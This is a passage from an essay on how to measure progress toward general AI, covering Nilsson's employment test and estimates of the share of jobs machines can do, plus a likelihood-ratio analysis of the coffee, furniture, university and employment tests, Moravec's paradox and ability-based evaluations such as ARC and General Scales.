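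Employment in an occupation can fall sharply for reasons other than AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 530,000 computer programmers in 2000 and about 120,000 in 2023. Most of this fall came before language models could write useful programs. Companies sent some of the work abroad and gave much of the rest to people with the title "software developer". Anyone who measured AI progress by the number of programmers would have concluded that machines had taken over most of the occupation while people were still writing nearly all the code.

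Automation very rarely eliminates whole occupations. The economist James Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced about 270 occupations listed in the 1950 US census and found only one, the elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because a machine took over the work. Some others had disappeared because customers stopped wanting the service or because a different technology replaced it, as happened to telegraph operators. Yet machines took over a vast number of tasks in the same period. If AI follows this pattern, the number of surviving occupations will be a poor measure of what it can do.

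### An estimate of Nilsson's fraction

No simple calculation turns these figures into Nilsson's fraction. GDPval and APEX-Agents measure tasks from occupations chosen because they are well paid and done at a computer. The RLI measures projects, but covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and no permanent jobs. TheAgentCompany simulates a workplace, but doesn't test months of work. Adoption and employment figures cover the whole economy, but depend on prices, laws and habits as well as AI's ability. Any estimate for Nilsson's 22 jobs therefore requires some guesses, which should be easy to see and change.

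On the strict reading, a machine has to do a whole job acceptably, with no more supervision than a person would get. No system has been shown to do this for any of the 22 jobs. Proofreading is the most likely exception, since it requires little conversation and no physical work, and the OECD's experts thought in 2022 that AI could handle grammar and spelling. Counting it would give a score of one in 22, or about 5%. But the country has only several thousand proofreaders, so a score weighted by number of workers would still round to zero.

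On the loose reading, the score is the share of tasks that machines can do. The estimate below assumes they can do 50% to 80% of the tasks in desk jobs. The upper figure is a little above GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval, because work can be acceptable without matching an expert's. The lower figure allows for the much lower scores on APEX-Agents and for unclear requests, meetings and confidential files, which GDPval leaves out.

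For jobs that mostly require someone to be present, the assumed share is 15% to 35%, which covers tasks such as bookings, rotas, reports and customers' questions. For manual jobs it is 0% to 10%, which covers record-keeping and some packing and assembly by robots. There is less evidence for these two ranges than for the assumptions about desk jobs.

| Reading | Assumptions | Score by job title | Score by number of workers |
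|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: whole jobs | No job passes, or only proofreading does | 0–5% | About 0% |
| Loose, low estimate | Desk 50%, presence 15%, manual 0% | 21% | 10% |
| Loose, high estimate | Desk 80%, presence 35%, manual 10% | 40% | 26% |

The fraction in late 2026 is therefore between 0% and 5% on the strict reading and between 10% and 40% on the loose one. Further progress on desk work would do little to raise the score weighted by number of workers. If machines went from doing half of the tasks in the seven desk jobs to doing all of them, that score would rise by about three percentage points, whereas a robot that could do half of a home health aide's work would raise it by about 15.

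## How well the tests separate narrow from general competence

A score on the employment test shows how much work machines can do, but not whether one general system or many narrow ones can do it. The other tests have a similar problem. As first written, none of the four can establish by itself that a machine has general intelligence. How close each one comes depends largely on what the builders know about the task beforehand.

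### The chess precedent

AI researchers once treated chess as a test of general intelligence, much as Hall and Goertzel later treated making coffee and earning a degree. In 1958, Newell and colleagues predicted that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human thought. MIRI also quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence.

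Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. This method didn't help it do anything else. Even Go, another board game with simple rules, took AI researchers nearly 20 more years and a completely different approach, as the OECD's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* points out.

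Chollet notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that people do use general abilities to play chess. Someone who plays well has had to learn, plan and concentrate, and can use those abilities elsewhere. In 1958 the only strong chess players anyone had seen were people, so it was easy to assume, mistakenly, that a strong machine would need the same abilities.

Newell and colleagues had partly foreseen the problem. They accepted that chess might be playable by some trick as different from human thinking as the wheel is from the leg, but they saw "nothing of this sort in sight". Hall's argument about the coffee test has the same weakness, because it covers only the shortcuts he could think of in 2009, which he judged too expensive.

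DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, played chess better than Deep Blue and was much more general. It learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Someone who saw only the chess games could not have known that AlphaZero's method worked for other games and Deep Blue's didn't.

### What a pass is worth

A pass is evidence of general intelligence only if general systems are more likely to pass than narrow ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

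likelihood ratio = P(pass given general) / P(pass given narrow)

To use the likelihood ratio, an observer states her earlier opinion as odds and multiplies them by the ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that she thinks there is a 10% chance that a robot has general intelligence, which is odds of 1 to 9. She expects a general robot to pass the coffee test 80% of the time and a narrow one 2% of the time. The ratio is 40, so a pass changes the odds to 40 to 9, or a probability of 82%. If she thinks a narrow robot would pass 20% of the time, the ratio is only 4, and a pass raises the probability to 31%.

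The chess enthusiasts in effect put the figure near zero. Hall's economic argument later implied about 2%. Cheap recordings of people making coffee have since raised it, though nobody knows by how much.

With pass rates of 80% for general robots and 20% for narrow ones, a general robot is a quarter as likely to fail as a narrow one (0.2 / 0.8), so a failure lowers the probability that a robot is general from 10% to about 3%. But a program without arms is certain to fail whether it is general or narrow, so the ratio is 1 and the failure doesn't change the probability.

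Passing a test can be good evidence of general competence even if many general systems fail it. If 80% of general systems and 2% of narrow ones would pass, the ratio is 40. If poor hardware cut both rates to a tenth, to 8% and 0.2%, the ratio would still be 40.

The chance that a machine with only narrow competence passes also depends on who enters. A prize for making coffee would attract teams that build machines specifically to win it. A pass would be better evidence of general competence if it came from a household robot whose makers had never thought about the test.

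Passing two tests is better evidence than passing one, but an observer can multiply the two ratios only if, among systems of the same kind, passing one test doesn't make passing the other more likely. Good hands help a narrow robot both make coffee and assemble furniture, so passing those two tests would be weaker evidence of general competence than passing the coffee test and earning a history degree. Wang (2022) concludes in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that every test contributes some evidence but no single test is conclusive.

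The calculation also assumes that every system is either narrow or general. *Levels of AGI*, a framework that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the same assumption. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this two-way split and propose five degrees of generality, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. Scientific American adds that the DeepMind framework doesn't specify how many tasks a system must do to count as general. Current language models fall between the two categories, which matters a good deal for the university test.

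### The four tests side by side

The table judges each test in its original wording, without the additional rules that would improve it.

| Question | Coffee | Furniture | University | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a narrow system pass? | Probably, with enough recordings of coffee-making | Yes, if its builders know the product | Unlikely, but a broad system that learns nothing might | Not one alone, but many together can |
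| Can a general system fail? | Yes, without good hands | Yes, without precise hands | Yes, over laboratory work or admission | It can lose points on manual jobs |
| Do the builders know the task in advance? | They know the chore but not the home | The rules don't say | Mostly, since courses follow standard textbooks | They know the jobs but not each day's requests |
| Does it need a body? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the subject | For a third to a half of the job titles |
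| Can outsiders check the result? | Easily, apart from remote control | Easily, but not how engineers prepared the robot | They can check grades, but not easily who did the work | Only slowly and at great expense |

A model that passes 40 university courses without being rebuilt isn't narrow, but it may have known the material before it enrolled. A false pass on the university test would therefore probably come from a system with wide knowledge and little ability to learn. By contrast, a robot that has learned only to make coffee may have had to learn a lot, but only about one chore.

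Whether a general system can fail for lack of a body is partly a matter of definition. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that something could be intelligent without knowing anything about the physical world, and that it could in theory acquire physical intuition without a body, although a body would make this much easier. In the DeepMind framework, physical abilities make a system more general but aren't required. Both views support the table's answer of yes.

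The employment test is the best of these tests for assessing a program without a body. Such a program scores nothing for dishwashing but still earns points for proofreading, whereas it scores nothing on the coffee test.

*The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) makes several objections to tests that set one specific task. Developers learn little from a bare pass or fail, the rules are ambiguous, and the proposers assume that the task requires general intelligence. Chess supports the last objection, since programs without general intelligence play it well. The pass-or-fail objection is much weaker against the employment test, which measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, and organisers could fix most of the ambiguities by writing better rules.

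The entries on checking may seem too favourable to the household tests. A householder can tell whether she has a cup of coffee, but she can't tell whether the robot practised for ten hours or ten thousand, and the value of its pass depends on that. Companies seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to find out.

Organisers can keep developers from building a narrow system for a known task by choosing the task after the developers hand over the machine. The coffee test does this only in part, because developers know the task but not the home. The furniture test is currently the easiest of the four to pass with a narrow system, but it could become one of the best at detecting general competence if organisers used furniture designed specially for it. Inventing a new job for the employment test or a new academic subject for the university test would take far longer.

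### Many programs behind one selector

Setting many tasks makes it harder, but not impossible, to prepare a system for each one. The obvious way to cheat is to write a separate program for each task and add a selector that chooses between them. Adams and colleagues called this the "big switch statement", after an instruction in many programming languages that runs one of several blocks of code depending on a value.

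The roadmap paper does not rule out that human intelligence is itself something like a big switch statement, but it avoids encouraging anyone to build AI that way.

The paper's reply to the objection is that the separate programs would have to do much of the learning themselves. This is only partly convincing. A program that can learn from a teacher to build any structure of blocks does more than follow a fixed list of movements. But it may be unable to use what it learned when stacking plates, and that kind of transfer is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

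The same paper's video-game scenario provides a better defence, because the system must learn games that its developers didn't know about before the competition. A selector can't help with a game for which nobody has written a program. The first item in the paper's list of requirements, which is adapted from John Laird and Robert Wray, is likewise that new tasks must not require reprogramming.

Combining tasks would also expose a system that only selects a separate program for each task. Twenty-two programs might cover Nilsson's 22 jobs individually, but there are 231 ways to pair those jobs, and a small hotel, for example, may well want a receptionist who can also plan a convention.

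A single system can do several tasks without being generally competent. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports that Marcus proposed in 2022 requiring a single system to succeed at three or more of five tasks, including a version of the coffee test. This rule would prevent a company from entering a different machine for each task, but the company could still combine three separate programs with a selector that chooses which one to run.

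A large model trained on data about nearly every subject is harder to classify. The same network handles contracts, poems and computer code, and nobody wrote a program for each, so it isn't a switch statement in the ordinary sense. Many large models do contain a kind of selector, in a design called a "mixture of experts", where a small routing network sends each fragment of text to a few of many subnetworks. But the router and the subnetworks are trained together, and engineers don't assign subnetworks to subjects such as law or cookery.

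The 2012 reply doesn't work well for such a model. It assumes that a system will learn during the test, but a large model may have done nearly all its learning beforehand. If the training data included plenty of examples of every task on the list, the model could pass much as a switch statement would, with the examples taking the place of the separate programs.

A large model can do things that no one prepared it for, such as explaining a particular tenant's lease in the form of a sonnet, which a switch statement couldn't do. π0.7 also matched specialist robot models with one network, but π0.5 completed no furniture until researchers trained it on each product. So these models are much more general than a switch statement, but their performance on a long list of familiar tasks greatly overstates how well they would do on an unfamiliar one.

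Companies also connect models to calculators, search engines and other programs, which makes the whole system closer to one that switches between separate programs. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They point out that outsiders often can't separate the parts, and that the human brain has specialised modules too. They admit the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when given better tools, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

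Testing the whole system seems right for judging what it can do, but it doesn't show whether the system or its engineers did the adapting. Success on a new task is evidence of generality if the system found or wrote the tool it needed, but not if engineers added the tool after seeing the task.

### The expected order and the actual one

In his 2013 explainer for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser listed four tests in what he called their apparent order of difficulty: Turing, coffee, university and employment. The list doesn't include the furniture test, which was proposed later.

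Partial successes have come in a different order. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute typed conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The Loebner version Muehlhauser had in mind is much harder. Language models then did well on university coursework and many office tasks, while no robot has publicly passed the coffee test. On this evidence, the coffee test belongs somewhere near the end of the order, not second.

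Part of the original order still holds as a matter of logic. The full employment test must be at least as hard as the coffee test, because Nilsson's list of jobs includes housekeeper, and a housekeeper has to make coffee in other people's houses. The prediction looks weakest for the coffee and university tests, since a student can earn a history degree without making coffee.

Muehlhauser could still turn out to be right about the order in which machines fully pass the tests. If a machine enrolled at a university this month and robots learned to make coffee in strangers' homes by 2028, machines would pass the coffee test first, mostly because a degree takes years.

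### Moravec's paradox

People often explain the actual order with Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been improving at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it difficult because they have had little time to get good at it.

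Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks a skill's evolutionary age alone isn't enough to make it hard to automate. Communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that natural selection kept improving it.

People must inherit mostly a good way of learning, because evolution can't have stored the skills themselves in human DNA. Erdil estimates that the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes of information and the genome about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times less. A child still has to learn to pour, but she starts with a body and a brain that make pouring easy to learn.

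Erdil also explains that the paradox is surprising because people tend to judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Some mathematicians are perhaps ten times as productive as their colleagues, but nobody is ten times as good at carrying a cup, so carrying a cup seems easy. A judge who chose tests this way would pick chess long before making coffee.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it mostly reflects which problems researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers rarely discuss these tasks, and instead discuss ones like football, which is easy for people and hard for robots, or searching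 the web, where the reverse is true.

This effect could be strong. For example, if 100 tasks fell equally into those four groups, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines would have no correlation, but anyone who considered only the two interesting groups would find a perfect negative correlation.

Narayanan is right that Moravec's paradox isn't a law. Computer vision was a standard example of it until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. But he goes too far in saying that the paradox has no predictive power. In December 2024 Erdil used it to predict that AI would automate much of software engineering before the work of plumbers and car mechanics, and events so far have matched his prediction. However, he also considered how much training data existed for each task, and he could have predicted much the same order from that alone.

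The evolutionary explanation doesn't account for robots' gymnastics very well. Fortune (2025) reports that humanoids can do backflips but still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. All of these are physical skills, so how long ago movement evolved can't explain the difference. Narayanan's distinction between closed and open settings explains it better. A robot can rehearse the same backflip on the same flat floor thousands of times, but glasses and staircases vary.

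The distinction between closed and open settings also fits the four tests. A written exam is fairly closed, and a stranger's kitchen is very open. An office job has both closed and open parts, which may be why AI systems do much better on separate office tasks than on whole projects.

### What the lag in household skills means

Some researchers see the lag as a sign that current methods are missing something basic. The best known is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. He has often asked why AI can pass the bar exam when no robot can yet clear a table and load a dishwasher, which a 10-year-old can do without training. He also often cites the fact that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

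LeCun also estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as is in the text used to train the largest language models. The child learns how objects behave and the language model doesn't, so he concludes that text is the wrong source to learn from. He wants systems that learn, largely from video, to predict what will happen in the physical world.

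The usual reply is that robots have lacked both the data and the bodies. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) cites an estimate that a major pooled collection of robot recordings contains about 1/200,000 as many tokens, or units of data, as the text used for large language models. Touch helps people find things they can't see, but the survey says that most robot datasets leave it out and that hardware limits will make this hard to correct soon.

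Hardware can make a chore impossible for a robot, however intelligent it is. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt one of Holson's laundry challenges, an inside-out dress shirt, because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The robot turned a sock inside out instead, a task it learned from about eight hours of data.

Letting a skilled person control the same robot can show whether the hardware is to blame for a failure. When people tried to fold shirts with industrial arms, they did no better than π0.7, so the arms may well have been the main limit. In *PAIR*, however, a human operator completed every task and the models completed none, so the robot's hands can't explain the models' failure.

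The argument about data partly supports LeCun's case. If robots need vast numbers of recordings to learn what a child picks up in a week, they learn much less efficiently than the child. This counts against their having general intelligence if the more important half of the definition is how quickly a machine learns an unfamiliar task. If the range of tasks it can do matters more, scarce data is a practical obstacle that companies can pay to remove.

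### Measuring abilities instead

Perhaps researchers should directly measure how a machine learns. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo argues in the OECD chapter that success at one task is a poor guide to what else an AI system can do. Robots have vacuumed floors for years without being able to clear a cluttered table. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes skills, such as playing the guitar, from abilities, which allow someone to acquire skills. The chapter lists 14 abilities that could apply to both people and machines, including navigation, planning and understanding other minds.

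Intelligence tests for people don't reliably measure the same abilities in machines. Psychologists group human abilities partly by noticing that people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on another, but a machine may do very well on one kind and very badly on the other.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 rubrics to rate how much each test question demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge. Researchers can estimate a system's level of each ability by seeing where it starts to fail as the demands increase. They then compare those levels with the demands of a new task to predict whether the system will succeed. A test that did this well would be more useful than the coffee test, because it would also predict how a machine would do at other tasks, such as laundry.

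According to *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this method, GPT-4o automatically rates each question from 0 to 5. This is a weakness, because if GPT-4o misjudges what a question demands, the resulting profile of abilities will also be wrong. None of the 16 scales in *Scales++* covers handling objects, so they couldn't predict whether a robot would spill the coffee during the coffee test.

Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were. Suppose two robots with the same built-in knowledge both learn to make coffee in 90% of new homes, one after 40 hours of practice and the other after 4,000. They would get the same score in the coffee test, but Chollet would rate the faster learner far higher. He says that developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or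 adding training data, but that neither makes the system better at generalising.

Wang expresses a similar idea mathematically. If S(t) is a system's score at time t, then S(t) measures skill, and its rate of change, S′(t), is closer to what people mean by intelligence. He would test a system repeatedly as it gains experience. A conventional machine-learning system stops improving after training, so S′(t) falls to roughly zero even if S(t) is high. On this view, Nilsson was right to ask for a machine that people could teach, but counting the jobs machines can already do measures skill rather than intelligence.

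*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that the whole concept reduces to it. Learning efficiency is also hard to calculate for a model trained on much of the internet, because nobody can say how much of its training data was relevant to a given task.

Developers can prepare for a learning test, too. Chollet's test, ARC, consists of small visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Wang thought it too focused on vision to be a fair test of other kinds of system. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the original version, after training on public ARC puzzles and using an enormous amount of computing power, and later models have done better. This was a real advance, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from learning efficiency and how much from the kind of preparation Chollet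 describes.

Combining several abilities into one score can also hide severe weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts human cognitive tests to produce an AGI score from 0% to 100%, averaged over ten areas, where 100% matches a well-educated adult. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that this average hides weaknesses and proposes stricter ones, such as the geometric mean. A machine that scored 90% in nine areas and zero in memory would average 81%, although it couldn't do any job that required remembering the previous day. With a geometric mean, it would score zero.

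Burnell and colleagues would test a system on ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, instead of giving it a single score. They would use tasks that its developers haven't seen and compare its results with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. One of their example profiles is a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. Most people would not fit this profile. Half of the sample falls below the median on any one faculty, and if the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all of them. The faculties are surely related, so the true share is larger, but still less than half. Requiring this profile for general intelligence would therefore wrongly fail more people than the coffee test does.

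The most serious gap is between abilities and practical results. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one that misunderstands people to struggle in complicated social situations, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate these links. They don't regard ability tests as a substitute for trying a system on its intended work, and give GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as examples of such trials.
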